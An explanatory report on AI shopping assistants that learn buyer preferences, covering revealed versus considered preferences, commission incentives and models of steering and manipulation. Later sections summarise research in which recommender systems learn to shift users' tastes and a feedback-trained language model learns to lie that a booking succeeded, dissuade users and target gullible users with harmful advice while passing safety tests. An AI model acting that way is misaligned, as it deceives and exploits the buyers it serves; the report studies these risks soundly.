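# Personal AI assistants that learn what buyers want, and how they can misread or steer them

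## What preference-tracking assistants do and what it means to want something

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that serves one person over many sessions, stores information about them and may act for them. A shopping assistant is an AI system that recommends or buys products, whether a retailer or an independent AI company runs it. Many assistants are now both. Most use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language.

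By December 2026 such assistants had reached the mass market. OpenAI offers ChatGPT subscribers "dots" that learn what matters to their users and can complete a purchase once the user approves it, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Meta has a rival, Muse. AI agents still account for a small share of e-commerce. The consultancy Bain & Company puts it at 0.4 percent of transactions worldwide, according to Realtid's Swedish news report *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*.

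Software that remembers shoppers is much older than AI assistants. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, a policy paper from the Washington think tank ITIF, traces it to the cookie, which the Netscape engineer Lou Montulli developed in 1994 so that a website could keep a shopping cart from one page to the next. In 1998 Amazon began to recommend products based on what its customers had bought and browsed. ITIF describes this as a change from "the user tells the system" to "the system learns the user", and mostly welcomes it because people dislike repeating themselves and a system that remembers them saves them searching. Critics reply that a detailed record of a person can also be used to influence them. This raises the questions of whether the record captures what the person wants, and whose interests the assistant serves when it uses the record or the trust that comes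 with it.

### From ranking products to acting for a buyer

A classic recommender system ranks items. On large platforms, as Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, quick rules first retrieve a set of candidates, a heavier model then scores each one, and a last pass adjusts the order, for instance to add variety. The score is usually a weighted sum of predictions about behaviour, sometimes with survey answers and quality checks mixed in. For a shop, a bare version would be

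score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(purchase)

where P is the probability that this shopper clicks on or buys this item, and the platform sets the weights w₁ and w₂. What the shopper wants enters the sum only through what the shopper is likely to do.

An assistant can do more than rank items. The survey *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) models it as a system that chooses at each turn whether to ask a question, search, filter, explain, or add an item to the cart. It keeps and consults a profile (lasting traits and summaries) and a memory (facts and episodes from earlier sessions). Lin and colleagues caution that many such systems still end by showing a ranked list.

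The largest change for shopping is that assistants can use language. An assistant can read a complaint that headphones hurt after an hour, which no log of clicks would contain, and save it as a note in plain words. Lazar and colleagues see an opportunity here, because people can inspect and correct a profile that they can read, and can add goals that no click expresses. But language also gives assistants more room to influence people. Besides putting a product at the top of a page, as a recommender can, an assistant can give a reason for choosing it that suits the person, and then buy the product for them.

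### One purchase, step by step

In June 2026 Visa brought its payment network into ChatGPT, so that the assistant could buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa (Fortune, 2026). As an example, a Visa executive described a person asking for wireless headphones under $150 and ChatGPT finding and buying a pair (Quartz, 2026). Suppose the buyer is a commuter who wears glasses and wants the headphones for the train. Last winter she bought a $280 pair as a present for her brother.

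The assistant starts by collecting signals such as the request itself, earlier chats, connected apps and shop accounts. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and work best with broad access, according to *OpenAI's Dots explained* in The Indian Express. Google's Gemini uses a customer's past Walmart purchases once the customer links the two accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Google chatbot can now shop for you at Walmart and Wayfair* (2026). The commuter's present for her brother is now one of these signals, treated as if she had bought it for herself. A retailer's interests can also affect the signals, because a retailer shares only its own purchase history, which skews the assistant's picture of the buyer toward the brands that retailer stocks.

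The assistant stores some of this in memory. A note such as "needs earbuds for the gym" remains after the conversation ends, and the buyer may since have quit the gym. *The Future is Agentic* (2025), a paper on recommender systems of this type, lists avoiding stale facts as one test of a good memory. Correcting a memory can be clumsy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, users of dots can ask for certain information to go unused, but they cannot delete a single memory without deleting the whole dot. The operator also decides what kinds of information to record, and a firm that earns from sales has more use for "just got a raise" than for "trying to spend less".

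The assistant uses its notes to infer a preference profile, a working description in text or numbers of what the buyer likes, needs and intends. This inference goes beyond the record, as when the assistant takes one expensive audio product bought as a present to mean that the buyer likes expensive audio products. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) studies agents that keep learning after release, both from what users do and from what they say in conversation. If the operator counts a completed sale as success, such an agent will tend to learn whatever predicts sales.

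Clarifying questions can correct a bad profile. ChatGPT's shopping research tool asks about budget, features and who the item is for, according to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), and a question about the recipient would have revealed that the present was a gift. But the assistant chooses the questions, and if none is about glasses, she may not think to mention hers. The wording also matters. "How much noise cancelling do you need?" implies that she needs some, which would benefit a seller of expensive headphones.

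The shopping research tool then builds a shortlist. It looks up prices, specifications and reviews, shows candidates, and adjusts as the user marks them "More like this" or "Not interested". OpenAI concedes that the tool may get price and availability wrong. Commercial arrangements also limit what an assistant can list. Gemini's shopping feature draws on the stock of participating retailers, and companies including Amazon, eBay and Kohl's block or restrict outside agents, as Realtid reported. So the pair that suits the commuter best may be missing from the list because of a dispute between two companies.

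The recommendation presents facts as reasons to choose one pair over another. One pair offers "thirty hours of battery life", while another "lacks the premium sound you usually go for", a phrase that repeats the mistake about the present just as the buyer is deciding. Phrasing can influence people even when the facts stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients more readily choose an operation with a 90 percent survival rate than one with a 10 percent fatality rate. A seller with influence over the phrasing could therefore sway buyers without falsifying any specifications.

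Payment is the last step, and the operator has its own interest in where the buyer pays if it earns a fee at some checkouts and not at others. According to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet*, the buyer can review the item and the total, approve with a face scan or fingerprint, and keep the card number from both the assistant and the shop. OpenAI also plans to let users approve some purchases in advance. Review is useful because agents often make mistakes. When Visa gave shopping tasks to 22 AI models from twelve developers, they failed in about 43 percent of attempts, and in more than half of those failures the agent bought a product that did not meet the request. In a survey by the identity-software company Okta, 67 percent of consumers were unlikely to let an agent buy without review, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). Reviewing a purchase protects buyers against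 a wrong colour or price, but it doesn't show them a better product that never reached the shortlist.

### Stated, revealed and considered preferences

Whether the commuter got what she wanted depends on what counts as wanting. A stated preference is what a person says they want, such as "under $150, and sound quality matters most."

A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, and it grew out of attempts to study demand without referring to anything in the mind. If the commuter picks a light pair from a shortlist that also has a heavier, better-sounding one, her choice reveals that she likes the light pair at least as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the simplest formal version: X is at least as good as Y for a person if there is some set of options that contains Y and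 from which the person chooses X. Under a standard consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, she then cannot choose the heavy pair and reject the light one from any other list that has both.

A considered preference is what a person would choose with good information, enough options and time to reflect. After wearing each pair over her glasses for an hour, the commuter might choose a third model she had never heard of. Lazar and colleagues also require self-control. The philosopher Richard Arneson goes further, requiring all the relevant information, a calm mood and no errors of reasoning.

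Considered preference is the natural standard for judging an assistant, but nobody can observe it. According to the Stanford entry, there seems to be no easy way to work it out from a person's actual preferences and circumstances. What people say and do is imperfect evidence of it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that people misreport their preferences and react to the wording of questions, while their behaviour depends on the options open to them. Choices also depend on beliefs. If the commuter thought the light pair sounded better, her choice reveals little about how much she values lightness.

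An assistant cannot avoid these difficulties by acting on its own estimate of what the buyer would prefer on reflection. If it spent $190 because it expected her to thank it later, it would override a limit she had set, which would be paternalistic. Some researchers also doubt that people have settled preferences to discover. The psychologist John Payne and colleagues argue that people construct an overall preference when asked for it, influenced by context and framing, so a clarifying question partly creates the answer. That weakens the idea of a single correct profile, but gym earbuds would still be a poor purchase for someone who wanted headphones for the train.

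### Misrepresentation, steering, manipulation and preference shift

If the assistant buys the earbuds because of the old note about the gym, that is misrepresentation. The term covers any profile, or purchase based on one, that differs from what the person wants, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone profits.

Now suppose the profile is accurate, two pairs suit her about equally well, and the assistant recommends the one whose maker pays the platform. She buys it. The assistant has steered her, which means it has moved her choice toward an option that benefits a seller or platform. She may lose nothing if the pairs really are equal, or she may be $40 worse off. If the assistant clearly disclosed the payment, the recommendation could still steer her, but she could give it less weight.

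Steering becomes manipulation when it keeps the person from weighing it, either by hiding its aim or by exploiting a weakness. The assistant might present the paid pair as an independent pick. Or it might use a note that she worries about her hearing to dwell on the danger, although the cheaper pair is just as safe. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, but nagging and guilt trips are open and still commonly count as manipulation. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers both hidden and open manipulation, because it includes deception and playing on a supposed weakness. Ashton and Franklin also hold that a person can be aware of manipulation and still fall for it.

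Intent is harder to establish with machines. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort the competing definitions of manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They are concerned with manipulation that no designer planned. A system that learns from clicks or approval may adopt manipulative tactics simply because those tactics score well. A definition that required a designer to intend the manipulation would miss such cases, which are likely to occur in shopping assistants.

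Preference shift is a change in what a person wants caused by the system serving them. After months of recommendations that praise studio-grade sound, the commuter comes to care about it and now wants a $400 pair. Her profile matches her wishes exactly, so a test for misrepresentation would not detect a problem. Perhaps there is none, if she is glad to have learned to listen more closely. Ashton and Franklin propose to separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones by asking about meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, a person with a guilty pleasure enjoys something but wishes they didn't. Some shifts come only from a change in belief. If the assistant correctly tells her that closed ear pads block more train noise, she will want closed pads, though she likes quiet no more than before.

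### Who pays for the assistant

Subscribers, advertisers and retailers can all fund an assistant, and each gives the company that runs it different incentives. Dots come with ChatGPT's $20-a-month Plus plan. A subscriber can cancel, so the company has a reason to keep her satisfied. But she may be satisfied with a poor purchase, because she rarely learns about the products she didn't buy. Advertisers pay to steer buyers toward their own products, and ChatGPT and retailers' assistants already carry advertising.

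A platform that charges commission earns money from each sale. With Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched in late 2025, users could buy inside the chat while merchants paid a fee, 4 percent of each sale according to Quartz. OpenAI said the fee did not influence product results. It retired the service in March 2026, after few merchants had joined, partly because of the fee. At 4 percent, the platform earns $6 on a $150 pair of headphones and $3.60 on a $90 pair. The difference is trivial on one sale, but over millions of sales the fee rewards the platform for whatever leads people to buy the more expensive pair or replace a pair that still works. A uniform rate also gives the platform a reason to favour enrolled merchants over all others, though not to favour one enrolled merchant over another at the same price.

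A retailer with its own assistant has a clearer incentive to keep shoppers, since it usually gains nothing by sending them to a competitor. Financial Express reported that Amazon blocked Muse, citing privacy and security, while directing customers to its own assistant, Alexa. An incentive doesn't prove that an assistant acts on it, and a company may give up some income to keep its users' trust.

### Kinds of evidence

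Researchers study these questions in several ways, each with limits. Mathematical models and simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, for example that a system gains by changing its users' tastes, but not how often it occurs among real shoppers. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, measure whether an assistant recovers preferences that the testers planted, which are tidier than real buyers' preferences. Experiments with people are the best guide to cause and effect because the experimenter can randomly choose who sees a promoted product, but the stakes are often low and the sessions short. Tests that set a buyer's interest against a seller's show how a model behaves under particular instructions, which may not be the ones used in a finished product.

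Company documents and outside audits cover the finished assistants, but an auditor who finds a sponsored pair of headphones at the top of a list cannot always tell why it is there. Sales figures and surveys include by far the most people but are the weakest evidence of whether those people bought the right headphones.

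## Why past behaviour can misstate what a buyer wants, in theory

An assistant can misread a buyer even if the company behind it gains nothing from the mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) make this case in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, using a mathematical model of an online platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. They deliberately leave out advertising and profit, so any harm in the model comes from how the platform interprets behaviour.

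In their starting example, a party guest finishes a bowl of potato chips without much thought. The host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl. She empties it again and goes home wishing she had eaten fewer. The host meant well but treated what she did as proof of what she wanted. The same inference would probably have been fine with a bowl of salad, so the host can't solve the problem by never refilling anything.

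### Two decision-makers inside one user

The model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call system 1 and system 2. They count the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user goes through a stream of items, such as videos. After each item the impulsive self reacts first, and if the item appealed to it, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four quantities describe a visit:

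- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as she still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do with the time one item takes.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants another.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Then she has had enough, but she cannot leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W in lost time. Adding the two phases gives

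welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

where engagement is the expected number of items she consumes. The reflective self also decides whether to visit in the first place, and she stays away if she expects welfare to be negative.

The platform observes engagement but not welfare. Moreishness raises engagement and lowers welfare, while span raises both, so a long visit could be good or bad news. Take W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.5, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, and let the platform try out more and more moreish content:

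| Moreishness (p) | Engagement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Engagement triples and then collapses, which would baffle a company that assumed longer visits meant happier users. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the collapse to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks exactly where the user's welfare reaches zero.

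### When more engagement means less welfare

A real platform cannot set p, q and v directly. It selects content by features it can see, such as topic or format, and each feature comes with a hidden combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can reach a content manifold, and its shape determines whether maximising engagement helps or harms users. If better features raise value and span and nothing is moreish, engagement and welfare rise together. If the features raise only moreishness, the result is the one shown in the table above. Often moreishness and value rise together, because a gripping programme may also be a good one. Welfare can then rise for a while before it falls, while engagement keeps rising until the user quits.

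Their general theorem covers any manifold on which the most engaging content differs from the best content for the user. The most engaging content must then either be more moreish than the best content, or have a longer span and a lower value. A long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough is an example of the second case. A shopping assistant could do the same by spreading a simple comparison over twelve messages. But if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement leaves users close to the best they could get.

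To judge which situation it is in, a platform can survey users and check whether satisfaction rises or falls with time spent. It can count how many people visit, since longer visits by fewer people suggest moreish content. It can also insert a suggested break and see how many users leave. It needs some extra information of this kind. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an independent browser plug-in, built only to re-rank a feed for its user's benefit, would face the same problem if it had only behaviour to go on. A shopping assistant with no ties to any seller is in the same position.

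For simplicity, the model assumes that tastes stay fixed, items do not build on one another, and users correctly foresee how a visit will go. It also assumes that the reflective self is right, though someone who enjoyed eating the chips might disagree.

### From watching to buying

Buying differs from watching because the shopper picks from a list and has to pay. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to lists, where any item may trigger an impulsive choice before the reflective self has compared the options. A longer list gives the reflective self better options but makes an impulsive choice more likely. If each item has a 10 percent chance of triggering one, the overall chance is 27 percent for a list of three and 65 percent for a list of ten.

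As a made-up example, suppose an assistant offers the commuter 100 flash-sale audio gadgets and 100 audiobooks for the train each year. On reflection she would want 10 of the gadgets and 25 of the audiobooks. She buys all of these, and on impulse she also buys 30 percent of the gadgets she doesn't want. She never buys audiobooks on impulse. She ends up with 25 audiobooks and 37 gadgets, 27 of which she regrets. An assistant that treats purchases as a measure of taste will rank gadgets above audiobooks and may switch all 200 offers to gadgets.

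| In one year | Half gadgets, half audiobooks | All gadgets |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 62 | 74 |
| Purchases she wanted | 35 | 20 |
| Purchases she regrets | 27 | 54 |

Sales rise by 19 percent while the purchases she wanted fall by 43 percent. The assistant misrepresents what she wants without trying to steer her, and each new gadget she buys seems to confirm its profile of her. Returns would reveal some of her regret, but she may keep a $10 cable she never uses. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), behavioural data collected in bulk over-represent fast, emotional reactions. If so, this error could be common.

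Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, suggest a partial cure. In their model each item has an enrichment value, which is what the person gets out of it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. The person picks the option with the highest

λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to enrichment. Anwar and colleagues assume that λ is higher when people rate an item afterwards than when they choose it, because rating invites reflection. If so, a question a month after delivery tells an assistant more than the order did. They also warn against recommending only worthy things. One of them once rented a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, and sent it back four months later unwatched. Their system therefore weighs how enriching an item is against the chance that the user will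 pass it over. In simulations and on a set of film ratings, it did better than systems that took choices at face value and systems that ignored temptation.

The commuter might be able to correct the profile herself by refusing gadgets. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies a user whose reflective self controls whether she engages with an item but not for how long. If she spends three times as long on the tempting item as on the better one, she must refuse the tempting item more than two times in three before the algorithm gains by showing her the better one. Each refusal also means giving up something she would have mildly enjoyed. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and that the algorithm pulls the others toward its own objective. Letting users send a signal that takes a little effort, such as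 an extra click that brings no other benefit, greatly reduces the foresight they need. The "Not interested" button in ChatGPT's shopping research tool resembles such a signal.

### Good products that nobody gets to try

Profiles can also fail buyers who never act on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always take the option they value most, but the platform counts only whether they took something, not how much they liked it. It would count one sale whether the commuter bought a popular pair of headphones that she finds acceptable or an obscure pair that sits perfectly over her glasses.

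In a model studied by Besbes and colleagues, a platform shows a user two items in each round, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items have the same moderate average value for everyone. Niche items have an average value of −1 for most users and a very high one for a small fraction p, with an average of zero across the population. They prove that when p is small enough, the platform maximizes engagement by showing two popular items every time, so it never learns which users would have loved the niche items.

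The proposed remedy is to list one popular and one niche item, and to keep the niche item only while the user's choices suggest that she may be an enthusiast. This limits the loss of engagement, because other users can still choose the popular item. With the popular item's value set at 1, a platform that values the next round at 99 percent of the present one loses 0.12 percent of its engagement, while average user utility rises by 53.4 percent. A platform that values only the present round loses 10.6 percent of its engagement, and utility rises by 29.3 percent.

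The size of the gain depends heavily on an extreme assumption. The model assumes that enthusiasts value a niche item at (1 − p)/p, where p is their share of users. If they make up 1 percent of users, a niche item is worth 99 to them, against 1 for a popular item. They account for the whole average gain, and everyone else loses slightly during the trial. Few buyers would value any headphones at 99 times the bestseller, but the result does establish that a large loss to some buyers need not show up in sales. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of values, which the platform knew nothing about in advance. A simple rule was to mix the list for a fixed period and then show whichever type the user had picked more often. When high values were rare, this again raised utility substantially while reducing engagement only a little.

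People buy headphones only every few years, so an assistant has few purchases to learn from, and the less favourable figure of 10.6 percent may be the more relevant one. But a conversational assistant has an advantage over the platform in the model because it can ask whether the buyer wears glasses.

### Why economists trust choices

Economists have traditionally refused to rely on what people say they want, though an assistant might do better to believe buyers, given how unreliable behaviour can be. According to *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008), the usual objection is that self-reports, unlike actions, mostly have no real consequences. Anyone can say that they want sustainably made headphones, but a buyer who pays $40 more for them has given something up. People also describe the person they would like to be, as the renter of *Lawrence of Arabia* did.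 And choices are often a good guide. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves note that the calculus tutorial with the most views might simply be the best one.

Overriding a person's choices also risks paternalism. Beshears and colleagues doubt that choices always reveal true interests, but they would still choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism "without hesitation".

Some theorists hold that a preference, at least in economics, is just a pattern in choices. Beck (2024) objects in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. Thoma (2020) argues in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that the theory can survive if it gives the person's beliefs a limited role in describing the options. Sam then counts as choosing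 what she took to be avocado cream, and her choice reveals a preference for that. This may rescue the theory, but an assistant with only a purchase log still has no record of what the buyer thought she was buying.

Beshears and colleagues take a middle position, listing five circumstances in which choices are especially likely to depart from a person's real interests: when she passively accepts a default, when the decision is complex, when she has little experience of it, when marketers have influenced it, and when costs and benefits fall at different times. Defaults can have large effects. At four American companies, between 25 and 43 percent of employees had joined the retirement savings plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up, against 86 to 96 percent if the company enrolled them automatically. The enrollment method presumably did not change how much they wanted to save.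 Similarly, an assistant that reorders a product unless the buyer objects will record purchases that may not reflect what she wants.

Timing can make one person's choices contradict each other. Beshears and colleagues describe someone who gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. She considers a task with a burden of 4 and a benefit of 6 one period later. When she plans it for next month, she halves both numbers and expects a net gain of 1. When the day comes, the burden counts in full but the benefit still counts half, so she expects a net loss of 1 and backs out. An assistant could treat either choice, the plan or the refusal, as her revealed preference.

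Beshears and colleagues would give self-reports some weight, because they help to predict later behaviour and because people sometimes act for show, just as they talk for show. It is useful to ask how sure a person is of her choice. In an experiment with index funds, people who chose funds with low fees were more confident than those who chose expensive ones. By that logic, an assistant should learn less from a purchase the buyer was unsure about.

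### Preferences that take shape during the choice

Combining what buyers say with what they choose would work well if both were noisy measurements of one settled preference, but Payne and colleagues doubt that people have one. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews two decades of experiments that support this doubt. He argues that people form their preferences when they state them or make a choice.

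Slovic's best-known evidence comes from bets, some of them placed in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers compared two bets. The safe bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning $3 and otherwise lost $6. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning $19.75 and otherwise lost $1.25. About half chose the safe bet, but 87 percent of those who did set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that people pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the dollar amounts when setting a price. An assistant that asks a buyer which option they would pick may therefore get the opposite ranking from one that asks what each option is worth to them, even if the buyer answers both questions sincerely.

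The form of the question can also change which quality counts most. In a problem about two road-safety programmes, 67 percent of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4 percent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. When people choose, they give extra weight to the most important quality, partly because it gives them a reason they can defend.

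A buyer's choice also depends on the other options on the list. Beshears and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose a simple, risk-free investment more often as the number of alternatives grew. A buyer who picks the plainest headphones from a list of twenty may like plain headphones, or may only have wanted to stop comparing. If the assistant drew up the list, its record of her taste partly reflects which products it included. Asking her afterwards may not reveal what she wanted, since she may base her answer on reasons she got from the list.

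The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit these reversals by controlling for thirteen possible objections, but the reversals persisted. They did eventually disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This is consistent with *Constructing Stable Preferences*, in which Hoeffler and Ariely report that most researchers think people construct preferences in an unfamiliar category and develop stable ones with experience. A long record of coffee orders may therefore be good evidence of what someone likes, but a first purchase of noise-cancelling headphones is much weaker evidence, even though first purchases are where buyers have most use for advice.

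For such cases, Slovic endorses a proposal he made with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein for surveys about the value of nature. Those who design the questions should act as architects who help people build a defensible preference, rather than as archaeologists digging for an existing one. In a shop, that could mean asking the commuter about comfort, noise and price separately, and showing her how the ranking changes when she gives one of them more weight. The philosopher Douglas MacLean warned that doctors, who similarly help form their patients' preferences while informing them, must take care not to dominate them. A doctor is at least supposed to have no stake in which treatment the patient picks, but the company that runs a shopping assistant may profit from the preference it helps to build.

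## How an assistant can gain by steering buyers, in theory and simulation

An assistant may also influence buyers because it or the company behind it gains from doing so. Training can reward the assistant for changing what its users want, even if nobody at the company planned it, and sellers can pay the company for sales or attention. If the company refused the sellers' money, the assistant could still learn through training to change users' tastes.

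### Making users easier to satisfy

Suppose an assistant earns a point whenever the commuter buys something it recommended, and it is trained to earn as many points as possible over a year. It can score well by learning her tastes and finding products to match. But a purchase earns the same point if the assistant has changed her tastes, so it can also score well by moving them toward products that are easy to find, or toward one brand, so that her next purchase is easier to predict.

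Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user's taste is a point on a circle, and items closer to that point engage the user more. At each step, the system shows a list and the user picks an item, usually one close to their taste. Their taste then drifts toward what they expect to see in future, because liking what is on offer is convenient. All users start with similar tastes. They choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a system that moves their tastes there gets more engagement.

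Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted system, which considers only the next choice, with a long-term system that learned by trial and error to maximise total engagement. The long-term system pushed users far from their starting tastes and gathered them in one region. The short-sighted one did the same more weakly. The proposed remedy scores each choice three times and adds up the results:

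score = engagement by current tastes + engagement by original tastes + engagement by "natural" tastes

Natural tastes are those the user would have developed if the system had shown her random lists. A system loses points under this rule if it leads her to items she would not otherwise have liked.

| System | By current tastes | By original tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
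| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system looks best to a company that measures only current engagement. But judged by their original tastes, its users got nothing out of the items they chose. The penalty corrects this, as expected, because it trains the system on those same measures. The more useful finding is that the penalty reduces engagement by about 30 percent. A company that earns money from engagement would therefore have a strong reason not to use it.

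A real company cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 recorded sequences of lists and choices. The model ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the total for the unpenalised long-term system, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. A shop could use such a model to screen a new assistant before release, if the shop has a reasonable theory of how tastes lead to choices. The simulation does not show how common the problem is, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a system would gain by shifting users' tastes.

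### How far ahead the system looks

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out more generally when a system can gain by influencing people. In its main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates every later one +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him. Similarly, an assistant could gain by praising studio headphones to the commuter, despite a few refused offers, if the praise eventually made the commuter a keen buyer.

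They also prove a general version for a user whom the system can change once, permanently. If the changed user can give a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged user ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

Making the system short-sighted prevents influence that takes many steps to achieve, but not influence that benefits the system only in the short run. Clickbait wins a click today and loses the user's trust later, and only a system that looks ahead takes that loss into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. An assistant trained on today's sale might exaggerate a product's sound quality, while one trained on a year of sales would have more reason to avoid disappointing the customer, but also more time to change her tastes.

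### Learning from approval

Companies can also train language models directly on users' reactions, such as a thumbs up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users and generated their feedback, except in one setting where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generated the feedback.

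In the case closest to shopping, a user asks a booking assistant for a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to rate the assistant lower when it admitted the problem. After a few rounds of training, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of the trip with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

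Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying but talked more people out of booking, which is harder to detect. A buyer might take this for ordinary advice.

In a separate set of conversations about personal problems, only 2 percent of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. A shopping assistant's memory contains similar background information, so a detailed preference profile could help it pick out the buyers who are easiest to exploit.

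The experiments involved no real users, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The same behaviours appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are much weaker than current assistants. A stronger model might exploit feedback more skilfully or have safety training that holds up better.

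Shopping clearly meets one of these conditions, because users give feedback without seeing everything the assistant did. The commuter can rate the headphones she was offered but not those the assistant left out. The research prototypes mentioned earlier, shopping agents that keep learning from users after release, would collect this feedback. The simulations don't show whether real tastes move far enough to make changing them worthwhile. An assistant has little chance to profit from changing the taste of someone who buys headphones every few years, but it has many more chances with clothes and groceries.

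### Sending shoppers to the wrong store first

Payment from sellers gives a company a simpler reason to steer buyers. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) explains why a business that helps people find things may deliberately make them harder to find. Supermarkets, for instance, put bread and milk at the back so that shoppers walk past other products. The paper, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011, predates AI assistants, but its logic applies to any company that knows better than the shopper which store suits her and earns money when she visits.

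In the model there are two stores, and each shopper prefers one of them without knowing which it is. Every visit costs her some effort. The company chooses q, the probability that it sends her to her favourite first. A lower q produces extra visits to the other store, but some shoppers find the service too tiresome and stay away. A shopper who would visit only her favourite if she could find it uses the service when

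effort per visit ≤ (H + (1 − q)L) / (2 − q)

where H is the value to her of visiting her favourite and L the value of visiting the other store.

Consider the trade-off for 100 shoppers with H = 0.8, L = 0.2 and the effort of a visit spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the company always sends people to their favourite store first, 80 of them come, and 20 of those visit both stores anyway because visits take them so little effort. If it does no better than chance, only 60 come. The same 20 visit both stores, and half of the other 40 go to the wrong store before they find the right one.

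| What the company earns per visit | Favourite first every time | Favourite first half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $3 from the favourite, $1 from the other | $260 | $220 |
| $1 from the favourite, $3 from the other | $140 | $180 |

In the bottom row, the company loses a quarter of its shoppers and still earns 29 percent more. With these evenly spread costs, diversion is profitable whenever the store that suits the shopper less pays the company more. In one version of the model, diversion also pushes the stores to lower their prices, so it is not always bad for shoppers.

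### When the fear of losing users holds a company back

The shoppers in this model know how often the company misdirects them, and the company cannot change its policy once they arrive. If shoppers could not observe q, the company would gain by lowering it after they arrived, and they would expect this. Hagiu and Jullien find that recommendations could not then stay better than chance. A company therefore benefits from a reputation for good recommendations only if its users can tell good ones from bad. Users of today's assistants may well be unable to do so, because someone chatting with an assistant sees one shortlist and has little to compare it with.

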